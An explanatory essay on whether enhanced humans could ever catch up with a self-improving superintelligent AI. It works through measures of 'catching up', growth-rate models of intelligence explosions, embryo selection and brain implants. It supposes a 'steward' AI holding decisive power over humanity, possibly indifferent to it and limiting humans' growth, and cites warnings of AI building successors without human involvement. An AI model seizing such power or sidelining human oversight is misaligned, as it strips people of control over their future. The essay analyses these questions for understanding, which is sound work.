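# Could enhanced humans ever catch up with a self-improving AI?

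## What would it mean for enhanced humans to catch up with a self-improving AI?

Since the 1950s, writers on artificial intelligence have expected that machines able to design better machines would outpace humans. One proposed remedy is to raise human intelligence too, through genetics, brain implants or the transfer of minds to computers, until it roughly matches that of the machines. But if the machines keep improving meanwhile, the level humans are trying to reach will also rise, and they may never reach it.

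Suppose that a benevolent and very powerful AI offers to raise every willing person to its own level. On the day of the offer, the AI has an ability of 100 on a scale where an unenhanced human has 1. People accept, and after ten years of treatment they reach 100, but by then the AI has improved itself to 400. These people are prodigies compared with their grandparents, yet they have gone from 99 points behind the AI to 300 points behind. Even though we know all the facts of the case, it is unclear whether the humans are catching up, because the phrase has several meanings.

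### The steward, the humans and the loop

The AI in this case is a steward, a superintelligent AI that holds decisive power over humanity's future and is supposed to act for humanity's good, whether or not it does. The essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes an AI more capable than whole firms and societies, and able to take over every key decision about civilization's direction. It discusses the conditions under which people could come to believe that such an AI acted on their behalf. People would have to judge an AI more capable than themselves, a problem Conitzer explores through imagined memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with the ants' interests. Conitzer argues that no completely satisfactory arrangement seems to exist. People under a steward would be in the ants' position. They could not follow most of its reasoning, so they would have to judge it by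 its results, and one result they could see is how far behind it they remained.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every domain. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* adds in a footnote that a human with enough technological augmentation would also qualify. Humans could therefore become superintelligent and still trail the AI that helped them.

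*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, distinguishes three ways an intellect can be superior. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, and it need not be faster or made up of more minds. Enhancement might close one of these gaps and leave the others open. For example, a human mind running on a fast computer could think at machine speed and still be unable to grasp the ideas that were beyond it before.

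Human enhancement covers any technology that raises human mental ability. Candidates include brain implants and uploading, which means running a mind on a computer. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) discusses two genetic routes. One is selection among existing variation, which needs exponentially more samples the further it reaches beyond the ordinary range. The other is direct editing of many sites in the genome.

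The AI advances through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next. This is no longer only a thought experiment. In May 2026, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) described laboratories where humans were still involved but design cycles were getting shorter. A month later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned that AI would soon be able to advance itself without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

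### From "left far behind" to a level playing field

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea that machines could leave humans behind to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and to a first version that the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959. Good (1965) gave the classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" in which the intelligence of man "would be left far behind".

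Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often drop this proviso when they quote him. He also answered an objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself out of all recognition, bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. A single machine would then keep growing, as the steward does, instead of being replaced by a series of better ones.

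Good's passage treats human intelligence as fixed, so a machine whose intelligence grows without limit must eventually surpass it. If humans improve too, the conclusion also requires that they improve too slowly to keep up, which Good's argument about machine design does not establish. He even mentioned something that might help them improve. He wrote that facility with language would matter, so that the instructor could teach the machine rapidly and the machine could later teach the instructor.

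In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used "AI++" for an intelligence at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He saw four options for people in a world that contained machines above the human level: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. In isolation, humans have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. Chalmers compared this to a country that shuts itself off from progress elsewhere. In inferiority, humans share a world with the machines as lesser beings. He doubted that this would work, given how much faster the machines would run, and thought it would greatly diminish the significance of human lives. Even if the machines valued human happiness above all else, he much preferred a world in which humans were their "peers".

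The remaining option was integration, in which humans become superintelligent by enhancing the brain or by emulating it on a computer and enhancing the emulation. Chalmers expected that anyone who wanted to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems would probably have to give up the biological brain entirely in the long run. He also allowed that enhancement might come after the machines, because their designers had made them value human enhancement, which is very nearly the steward's offer.

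But an AI that keeps improving blurs the line between two of his options, integration and inferiority. The people in the opening case have integrated in any ordinary sense, since they have a hundred times the ability of their ancestors. They are also inferior to the AI they share a world with. Whether they count as its peers depends on the measure used.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for coping with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Most of the proposals would restrain the machines. Enhancement would instead give humans and machines "a level playing field", where advances in AI would no longer be a danger as long as people could make the same advances. The survey also records doubts about how long humans could keep up. The inventor Ray Kurzweil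 thought that connecting brains to computers would keep humans in step for only a couple of extra decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy judged uploading the most promising form of enhancement, but still thought it likely that AIs would eventually outperform uploads in every field.

They were interested in protection against machines that nobody could yet trust, and even temporary parity helps with that because it gives people time to find something better. Under a steward, the contest for power is already over. The remaining question is whether the humans can ever become its equals, and keeping up for a few decades would not answer it.

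### Four meanings of "catching up"

Parity means that enhanced humans and the AI have roughly equal mental ability. *A* is the AI's ability at a given moment, and *H* is the enhanced humans' ability at that moment. "Catching up" can mean any of the following.

- The difference, *A* − *H*, shrinks to zero.
- The ratio, *H*/*A*, approaches one.
- The time lag shrinks. The lag is how long ago the AI stood at the level that humans have reached now. If people today can do what the AI could do ten years ago, they are ten years behind.
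- Humans reach a fixed level, for example the AI's own level on the day of the offer, wherever the AI has got to since.

Continuing the opening case for another twenty years shows how these differ. In this example, the AI doubles its ability every five years, as it did before the offer. The human figures are generous and only illustrative.

| Year | AI | Humans | Difference | Ratio | Time lag | Level of 100 reached? |
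|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 33 years | no |
| 10 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 0.25 | 10 years | yes |
| 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 0.50 | 5 years | yes |
| 30 | 6,400 | 5,000 | 1,400 | 0.78 | 1.8 years | yes |

The humans fall further behind every decade when measured by the difference, but they are catching up quickly by the ratio or the lag. If the goal was to reach the level the AI had when it made its offer, they did so in year 10 and have since passed it.

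The reverse can also happen, with humans getting closer in score while falling further behind in time. Suppose the AI climbs steadily from 100 in year 0 to 110 in year 10, then nearly stops growing and reaches only 111 in year 20. Humans reach 100 in year 10 and 105 in year 20. The difference falls from 10 points to 6, and the ratio rises from 0.91 to 0.95. But the lag grows from ten years to fifteen, because the AI passed 105 in year 5.

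Some of the four meanings are easier to satisfy than others. If the difference shrinks to zero, the ratio must also go to one, provided the AI's own ability does not shrink toward zero, but the table shows that the ratio can rise while the difference grows. Reaching a fixed level is the easiest, because humans who improve without limit will eventually pass any given level, however slowly they improve. What happens to the ratio, however, depends on how the two growth rates compare.

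All of this assumes that intelligence can be measured as a quantity. Chalmers explicitly made this assumption as a simplification, using a single measure that assigns a value to any system and leaves out speed. He conceded that someone might deny that any one property deserves to be called intelligence. Even if such a property exists, whether the gap grows or shrinks can depend on the scale. If we count ability in doublings above the unenhanced human, 100 becomes about 6.6 and 400 becomes about 8.6. The people in the table are then 6.6 units behind at the start, 2 units behind in year 10, and 1 unit behind in year 20. The gap that widened on the original scale now shrinks, although the abilities being measured are the same.

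The time lag and the fixed level still work after this change of units, because they require only some way to tell that humans now are as able as the AI was at an earlier time. That makes them the safer measures for anyone who distrusts numerical scales of intelligence. But a short lag is good news only if the AI is not improving very fast. If the AI doubles its ability every five years, humans who are five years behind have half its ability. If it doubles every month, they are sixty doublings behind and have about a billionth of a billionth of its ability.

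### Why the answer matters for judging a steward

If enhanced humans can't match the AI even in principle, they will fall short however kind or indifferent their steward is, so the gap is no evidence of the steward's kindness or indifference. If they can match it, a lasting gap is partly the steward's choice.

What people can infer about their steward from a lasting gap depends on whether parity is possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they start with even odds on whether the steward means well or is merely indifferent. If parity is impossible, both kinds leave a gap for certain and the odds stay even. If parity is possible, suppose that a well-meaning steward would still leave a lasting gap in three cases out of ten (some populations may decline the treatment, for instance), and an indifferent one in nine out of ten. A lasting gap should then lower the probability that the steward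 means well from 50 per cent to 25. People who gave parity an even chance of being possible would end up at about 41 per cent. For a wide range of inputs, this uncertainty makes people suspect a good steward more than they should if parity is impossible, and a bad one less than they should if it is possible.

The gap is also worth watching as evidence of the AI's good will. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, argues that a superintelligent AI with even slight regard for humanity could give people excellent lives using a trivial share of its resources, because a good life takes few resources once the technology is mature. Growing to the level of the strongest AIs would take many more. A given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so a small allotment would limit humans' growth however well the AI treated them otherwise. If this is right, comfort is weak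 evidence of good will, since even a nearly indifferent AI could provide it. Willingness to give humans room to grow would be stronger evidence, because the AI would have to give up more resources.

Not everyone will see a lasting gap as a harm. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that a disparity in ability does not by itself take away people's agency, any more than the laws of physics do, and that weaker minds in a superintelligent world could still make their own decisions and mature in their own way. A commenter on the essay objected that people might simply defer to the AI and let their skills wither, which seems at least as likely. Either way, a steward could let humans run their own lives without making them its equals, or the reverse.

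Its record will also depend on which kind of catching up it promised. The steward in the opening case offered to raise people to its own level. It did so within ten years if it meant its level on the day of the offer. But if it meant its level as it kept improving, people were still behind after thirty years. They could see only that the gap had lasted so far. To call it permanent, they would need to know something about how fast both sides were improving.

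## When does a difference in growth rates make the gap permanent?

The usual argument for a permanent gap is that the AI is ahead and improves faster than people do, so people will never catch it. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers with a flat "No". They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T. They allow that a cyborg horse could in principle match the fastest racing car, but argue that nobody could have built one in time.

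People under a steward face no such deadline. They could lose the early stages and still draw level centuries later, and an argument for a permanent gap has to rule that out. It needs to run something like this:

1. At some date, the AI's ability exceeds that of every enhanced human.
2. At every later date, the AI's ability grows by a larger percentage per year than the humans' ability does.
3. Therefore, enhanced humans never reach the AI's level.

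The conclusion follows from the premises because the ratio of the AI's ability to the humans' ability starts above one and keeps rising, so it can never fall to one. The doubtful premise is that the AI grows faster at "every later date". People could observe that the AI is growing faster now, or that it has grown faster so far, but neither observation shows that it always will. The simplest way to test the argument is to assume that the two sides improve independently, so the AI's discoveries don't speed up the humans.

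### An AI that doubles every year

Let the AI start at 10 and double every year, while enhanced humans start at 1 and double every ten years. These numbers are invented, and the real rates are a separate matter. If t is the number of years since the start, then:

A = 10 × 2^t

H = 2^(t/10)

After ten years the AI stands at 10,240 and the humans at 2. Dividing one by the other gives the AI's lead as a ratio:

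A/H = 10 × 2^(0.9t)

This ratio is the inverse of the earlier one, which makes the numbers easier to read. A ratio of 1 still means parity. In year 10 the ratio is 10 × 2^9, or 5,120, and it doubles roughly every 13 months.

To find the time lag, we look for the date at which the AI stood where the humans stand now. If the lag is L years, the AI's level at time t − L must equal the humans' level at time t:

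10 × 2^(t − L) = 2^(t/10)

Going from 1 to 10 takes about 3.32 doublings, so counting both sides in doublings gives 3.32 + t − L = t/10, and therefore:

L = 3.32 + 0.9t

In year 10 the lag is 12.3 years. It is longer than ten years because the AI reached level 2 more than two years before the start, assuming it was already doubling every year by then.

The 0.9 in this formula is one minus the AI's doubling time divided by the humans' doubling time. Each year, the humans fall another 0.9 years behind. If they doubled every five years instead of every ten, they would still lose 0.8 years per year, and even if they doubled every 13 months, they would lose nearly a month a year. The lag stops growing only when they double as fast as the AI, and then it stays at 3.3 years. So between two exponential curves, any lasting difference in growth rates, however small, makes the gap permanent.

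Analysts already use time lags to compare AI systems. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had been an average of four months behind the best closed models on an index of general capability. For skills in cyberattack and defence, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October. The lag for enhanced humans would presumably vary by subject too, and they might be three years behind the AI in one and forty in another.

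### Seventy years of falling behind

If the AI still starts at 10 but gains 10 points every year instead of doubling, its curve becomes A = 10 + 10t. The humans' curve stays the same, doubling every ten years.

| Year | AI | Humans | Difference | AI ÷ humans | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 years |
| 10 | 110 | 2 | 108 | 55 | 10.8 years |
| 30 | 310 | 8 | 302 | 39 | 30.2 years |
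| 50 | 510 | 32 | 478 | 16 | 47.8 years |
| 70 | 710 | 128 | 582 | 5.5 | 58.2 years |
| 90 | 910 | 512 | 398 | 1.8 | 39.8 years |
| 100 | 1,010 | 1,024 | −14 | 0.99 | humans ahead |

The difference and the lag both grow until about year 72. A commission reporting in year 70 could correctly say that the gap had widened every year since the offer, yet humans overtake the AI just before year 100.

The AI grew by a larger percentage than the humans only until about year 13, when its lead peaked at a factor of 57. After that the humans grew faster in percentage terms, though the gap in points kept widening for decades. Whether the gap is permanent depends on growth in the long run, so humans could start out slower and still catch up.

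In the table, humans briefly match the computer and then pass it. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes the same pattern with the roles reversed. In its "linear takeover", machine intelligence grows at a constant rate and passes a fixed human level without needing to accelerate. The paper quotes the writer Vernor Vinge's answer, "Yes, but only briefly", to the question of whether computers would ever be as smart as humans.

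A self-improving AI's capability could grow only linearly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the record of computing looks roughly linear. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, people applied exponentially more computing power, and performance improved linearly at best. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each further step in capability requires multiplying compute by a constant factor, capability will rise linearly. If capability grows in proportion to compute, it will rise exponentially. They think that either could happen, or anything in between.

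The humans in the table also need a great deal of luck, because they have to keep doubling their ability for a century, until it is a thousand times that of their ancestors. The AI's slowdown helps them only if they don't slow down in the same way. If their ability also grew linearly, by one point a year to the AI's ten, they would never catch up, and their lag would grow by 0.9 years per year, as it did when both sides grew exponentially.

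### The verdict can depend on the scale

Part of Thorstad's evidence depends on how progress is measured. Chess and Go researchers use Elo ratings, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If a program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent improve exponentially, so the same history of chess programs can be described as either linear or exponential growth. This does not refute the evidence on weather or proteins.

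Whether the humans seem to be catching up can depend on the scale used to score ability. Suppose that after t years the AI's score is t + 10 and the humans' score is t. In year 10 the AI has twice the humans' score (20 against 10). By year 1,000 the scores are 1,010 and 1,000, and the ratio keeps falling towards one, so the humans seem to be catching up. If we relabel every score s as 2^s, nobody's ability or rank changes, but the ratio is always 2^10, or 1,024. If we relabel s as 2^(s²) instead, the ratio grows without limit.

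The humans are exactly ten years behind on all three scales, because the time lag does not depend on the units. Whoever is ahead on one scale is also ahead on the other two.

The original argument holds up less well. With the shared numbers, the AI's ability doubles every year and the humans' every ten years. If ability is measured in doublings above the unenhanced human, the AI's score after t years is t + 3.32 and the humans' score is t/10. On this scale the humans grow by a larger percentage than the AI at every date, and the ratio of the AI's score to theirs falls slowly towards ten. The premise about percentages is now false, but the conclusion is still true, since the humans never draw level and their lag still grows by 0.9 years per year.

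A better premise compares the two sides at the same level instead of on the same date. If humans always take at least as long as the AI did to get from one level to the next, their lag can never shrink, and they will never catch up as long as the AI keeps improving. This premise works on any scale that preserves the order of the levels. It also explains why the lag began to shrink in year 72 of the straight-line case. The humans were then at about level 144 and gaining ten points a year, the same speed at which the AI had passed that level. After that, they rose through each level faster than the AI had.

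### What self-improvement does to the curve

So far the curves have been arbitrary. A theory of self-improvement should say where they come from, and the usual starting point is an equation in which the AI's present ability determines how fast it improves:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate at which ability rises, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly that rate depends on current ability. If r is 0, ability has no effect on the rate, so it rises in a straight line. If r is 1, an AI with twice the ability improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. If r is 2, an AI with twice the ability improves four times as fast.

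Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. When r is below 1, doublings take longer and longer, and growth is slower than exponential. When r is 1, they all take the same time, and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many fit into a finite period and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity and this kind of growth hyperbolic. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, calculates that the time until the singularity is one divided by the product of r − 1 and the initial growth rate.

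In the table below, every AI starts at 10 with an initial growth rate of one doubling a year. The humans start at 1 and double every ten years.

| r | Each doubling takes | AI in year 10 | Do the humans catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long as the last | 199 | yes, about year 147 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times as long | 1,936 | yes, about year 566 |
| 1 | the same time | 10,240 | never |
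| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 1.35 million | never (AI infinite after 14.4 years) |
| 2 | half as long | already infinite | never (AI infinite after 1.4 years) |

If humans keep growing exponentially, whether they ever catch up depends only on whether r is below 1. But the time it takes also matters. With r at 0.99, they would need more than 5,000 years. Mathematically, the gap would not be permanent, but I doubt that would matter to anyone living in its first thousand years.

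Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite time. A permanent gap requires more than the weak singularity, since humans might overtake the machines again, but less than the strong one. Exponential growth in machine intelligence is enough if human intelligence grows more slowly.

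Few people expect an actual infinity. Sandberg treats a predicted infinity as a sign that something outside the model will take over before then. Thorstad describes a 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and predicted infinitely many people by 2026, but population growth slowed decades before that date. He also describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence grows hyperbolically, doubling in 7.5 months, reaching a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becoming infinite at 18. Almost all the growth comes in the last few days, when the equation is least trustworthy.

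### Followers on the same road

The humans in that table had a different growth law from the AI. If enhanced humans instead followed the same law and only started at a lower level, one might expect them to end up level with the AI.

If the speed of improvement depends only on the present level, the AI's head start produces a constant time lag. The humans will pass through every level exactly as the AI did, only later. How this lag affects the ratio of the AI's level to the humans' depends on r. If both improve linearly along the same path, the ratio tends to one. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio never changes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that if the United States has eight times Britain's output and both economies grow at the same exponential rate, the United States will always have eight times Britain's output.

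When r is above 1, the same growth law produces very unequal results for two sides that start at different levels. The Forethought essay calls this growth superexponential, because the growth rate itself keeps rising, and shows that an initial lead in output widens until the leader produces nearly everything. In the table's r = 2 case, an AI that starts at 10 becomes infinite after 1.4 years, when humans who start at 1 have only reached 1.1. The humans become infinite 13 years after the AI, even though they are as good at improving themselves as the AI was at their level. The essay's main reservation is that laggards can copy the leader's discoveries, which would break the assumption that the two sides improve independently.

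### Why a runaway needs ever shorter loops

Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, thinks this equation makes runaway growth look too easy. In August 2026 he published an analysis in which he changes the equation in two ways.

He first allows other relationships between ability and speed of improvement. For instance, the speed might be proportional to A × log(A), which could happen if A counts AI researchers and each works somewhat better the more colleagues there are. Growth is then faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. The curve can reach infinity on some date only if the total time the AI spends passing through all levels of ability is finite. For A × log(A), that total grows without limit, though very slowly.

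The second change matters more. Improvement comes in steps, because somebody, or some AI, has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help design the next. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. Suppose it is always one year, and that each round adds the square of the AI's present ability, which is the discrete version of r = 2. Starting from 10, the AI reaches 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. These jumps are enormous, but only finitely many can happen in a finite number of years, so the AI's ability stays finite. The same is true for any finite improvement per round, as long as the generation time cannot fall below some minimum above zero.

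Ord's theorem gives two conditions, and growth reaches infinity in finite time exactly when both hold:

- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Ord names this the Zeno condition.
- The gains from successive loops add up to more than any finite amount. He names this the boundlessness condition.

Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other, as Ord's extreme examples show. Suppose that the loops take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and that each loop multiplies A by 2^A. An AI that starts at 10 has a score of more than 3,000 digits after two loops, but it never reaches infinity in finite time because the loops don't shrink quickly enough. A million of them take about 14 years. Now suppose that the loops shrink slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, but that the nth loop adds only 1/n of a point.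 This AI gains about 14 points in its first million loops, but it reaches infinity after about 101 years.

Whether a curve eventually becomes infinite is a poor guide to who is ahead in any given century. Humans who start at 1 and double every ten years would overtake the second AI around year 70 and stay ahead for three decades, until the last day before it became infinite. They would never come near the first AI, even though that AI never becomes infinite.

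The simplest loop that meets both conditions comes from a paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's version, AIs take over the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … is four years, after which speed is infinite. By then, enhanced humans with a generation time of ten years would not have finished one loop.

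Solomonoff's original 1985 paper, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumes slower rates. The cost of computing halves every four years, then every two years once the AI community matches the human community of computer scientists. The paper combines two equations: the AI community grows with spending and with the computing power a dollar buys, and that computing power improves faster the larger the community is. Together they make the AI community grow roughly with the square of its size, which is the case r = 2. If people spend enough each year to buy, at the starting price, the equivalent of the whole human community, the AI community becomes infinite in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity either, and thought it more likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in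 those eleven years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. An AI may be able to redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quick improvements cover only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so he expects their gains to run out if the slower improvements don't progress.

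### The likely phases, seen from behind

If the generation time has a minimum, and each loop improves the AI by a constant proportion, Ord expects growth in four phases. At first humans do the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. Then AI takes over more of the work, the loops shorten, and growth is faster than exponential. Once the loops can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, ability reaches some limit and levels off.

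As an example of the middle phases, suppose the AI starts at 10 and doubles with every loop. The first loop takes a year, and each loop is 10 per cent shorter than the last. If that continued for ever, the AI would reach infinity in exactly ten years. Now suppose no loop can take less than a month. The AI reaches this floor a little after year 9, and by year 10 it is at about 86 billion. The humans, who double every ten years, have gone from 1 to 2. The floor prevents an infinite gap, but I don't think it helps the humans much. From then on the AI doubles every month, and the humans fall behind by more than 0.99 years per year.

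A floor helps the follower more if each loop adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion. Ord notes that growth would then become linear, and humans who kept doubling would eventually overtake the AI, as they did in year 100. He judges a constant proportion plausible, but his theorem doesn't establish it. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he also said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. Even without one, the follower could struggle to catch up, because if self-improvement only moved the AI along the old curve ten times faster, the AI would still make a decade of progress every year.

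The last of the four phases is the only one in which slower humans gain on the AI just by continuing to improve. How high the limit is, and whether it is the same for humans and the AI, are separate questions.

People living through this would find it hard to tell which growth curve the AI was on. The two AIs from the start of this section, one doubling every year and the other gaining ten points a year, both stand at 20 after the first year. A few more years would separate these two, but no finite record can distinguish growth laws in general. Kendiukhov observes that any of the growth laws can fit any present growth rate if the constant k is chosen to match. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because slow growth at one stage can give way to faster growth at another. Ord suggests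 that leading AI companies might have to report their generation times. People who wanted to know whether they could ever catch their steward would need the same information about themselves, including why each of their own loops takes as long as it does.

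## Why would humans improve more slowly than an AI?

One round of improving an AI model, from the idea for a change to testing whether it helped, takes months. One round of embryo selection includes a wait of about twenty years for the child to grow up.

Over a long period, the number of rounds of improvement can matter more than the gain from each one. Suppose an AI improves by 10 per cent per round and completes a round every six months. In the 20 years a child takes to grow up, the AI will complete forty rounds and become about 45 times as able. If humans complete one round in that time, it would have to make them 45 times as able just to keep the AI's relative lead from growing. A steward could tell humans what to change, but each round would still take as long as a child takes to grow up.

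### A few IQ points per generation

Companies already sell embryo selection. When a couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) has several embryos, a company can read each embryo's genome and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The total, called a polygenic score, predicts a trait such as height or intelligence. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 essay, reports that the company Herasight expects choosing the best of five embryos to raise the child's IQ by about six points.

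The arithmetic behind such estimates is short. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. Siblings differ less than strangers do, because only half of a population's genetic variance lies within families. If a score predicts a share v of the variance in IQ, the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √(v/2). The best of several embryos will on average be e of these standard deviations above the couple's mean, where e is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. So:

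Gain in IQ points = 15 × e × √(v/2)

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev, a sceptic, sets v at 14 per cent, which he treats as the most that a predictor of this kind could achieve. At that value, the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and choosing the best of ten gains about 6 points. Gusev points out that one person's score typically changes by 8 points between two tests a month apart.

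Herasight's figure of six IQ points from only five embryos would require v to be about 24 per cent. Much of the disagreement probably comes from noise in short IQ tests, because correcting for it raises the share of real ability that a genetic score seems to predict. Who is right hardly matters to whether humans could catch up with an AI. The table gives the gain in IQ points for several values of v.

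| Share of variance predicted | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 14% | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| 24% | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| 70% | 10 | 14 | 29 |

The bottom row is close to what someone with perfect knowledge of the genome could achieve. It uses the estimate in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that genes account for more than 70 per cent of the variation in IQ. The right-hand column would require a new technology for making eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, which would give couples far more embryos. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes this prospect. With both advances, an average couple's child could expect an IQ of 129, which about one person in 36 exceeds today. That would benefit the child greatly, but it is far below superintelligence.

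Genetic predictions of IQ have improved much faster than anyone can check them. *Embryo selection*, an online analysis, estimated in 2016 that using the best available genetic score to choose among ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points. Nine years later, a company was promising twice that gain from choosing among five. But the first baby born after polygenic selection, which the company Genomic Prediction announced in 2021, won't be an adult until about 2039.

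*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* considers it common sense that scores that work on adults will also work on embryos, but acknowledges that testing this directly would take years to decades. *PEStimate*, a paper on disease risk, lists the lack of any experimental check among the standard criticisms. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that fertility clinics don't offer the screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned that it isn't ready.

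Some results also remain unexplained. Gusev describes a study of British families in which the genetic variants that directly raised a child's cognitive ability tended to go with lower ability when they acted through the family instead. He suspects hidden confounding and doesn't conclude that the genes really have opposite effects. Still, a cautious person would want to understand this result before applying genetic scores to a whole generation.

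Laboratories might one day breed several generations of embryos in a row by making eggs and sperm from each generation's cells, with each generation taking a year or less. But every generation would rely on the same untested predictions from genetic scores. The further the embryos went beyond the range found in living people, the less evidence there would be that the scores still worked.

### Changing a brain that is already in use

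Embryo selection can't help people who are already alive when the steward makes the offer. To help them, the steward would have to alter adult brains, which is hard to do by editing genes. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, an online post, points out that much of the variation in human ability comes from genes that act while the brain is first developing, so editing them in an adult may have little effect.

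Gene editing in the brain is at an early stage. In 2025, researchers at the Broad Institute and the Jackson Laboratory corrected single disease mutations in the brains of living mice. Raising intelligence this way would probably require changing hundreds of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, in billions of cells.

Enhancements would also have to be tested on people. If a new version of an AI model turns out worse than the old one, engineers can delete it, but a failed brain treatment could leave a person with lasting harm. Human trials of an ordinary drug often take six years or more, and researchers testing an enhancement would have to watch for subtler harms, such as a change of character. Yudkowsky warned that small changes in the brain's chemistry can already cause mental illness, and that the risk of insanity grows the further a brain moves from the range it evolved for.

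AI would speed up some kinds of research more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts the largest gains in fields where reasoning or simulation is enough, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. Much of the work of improving an AI is of the first kind, while enhancing adult brains is more like drug development. AIs doing both kinds of research would therefore improve AI faster than they improved humans.

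Brain implants avoid the problem of genes, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It page that people already have good channels into and out of the brain. A screen delivers words to the visual cortex, which is very good at absorbing them. An implant that taught people faster than reading does would have to fit new knowledge into their existing beliefs and skills, and nobody knows what format the brain stores these in. It would be similarly hard for an implant to improve on keyboards and steering wheels as ways of turning thoughts into actions.

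In 2023, a team at Stanford University reported a brain implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, and an average typist manages about 50. The implant was a major advance for someone who could no longer speak clearly, but it would offer little to someone who could. Even a much faster one might not make its user much cleverer. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thinks people are limited by how fast they think rather than how fast they can communicate.

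Human thought is slow because nerve tissue carries signals slowly. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at roughly 100 metres per second, so a signal needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer 300 kilometres wide could send signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does. Making the brain larger would slow it down, and the skull has no room for a larger one.

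Energy limits the brain too. It runs on about 20 watts, around a fifth of what a resting body uses. Machines are less efficient than brains at many tasks, but a contributor to *contra yudkowsky on ai doom*, an online debate, argues that this hardly matters when an AI can draw on a power station. Even if a machine needed a thousand times as much power as a brain to do the same thinking, one gigawatt would supply 50,000 such machines.

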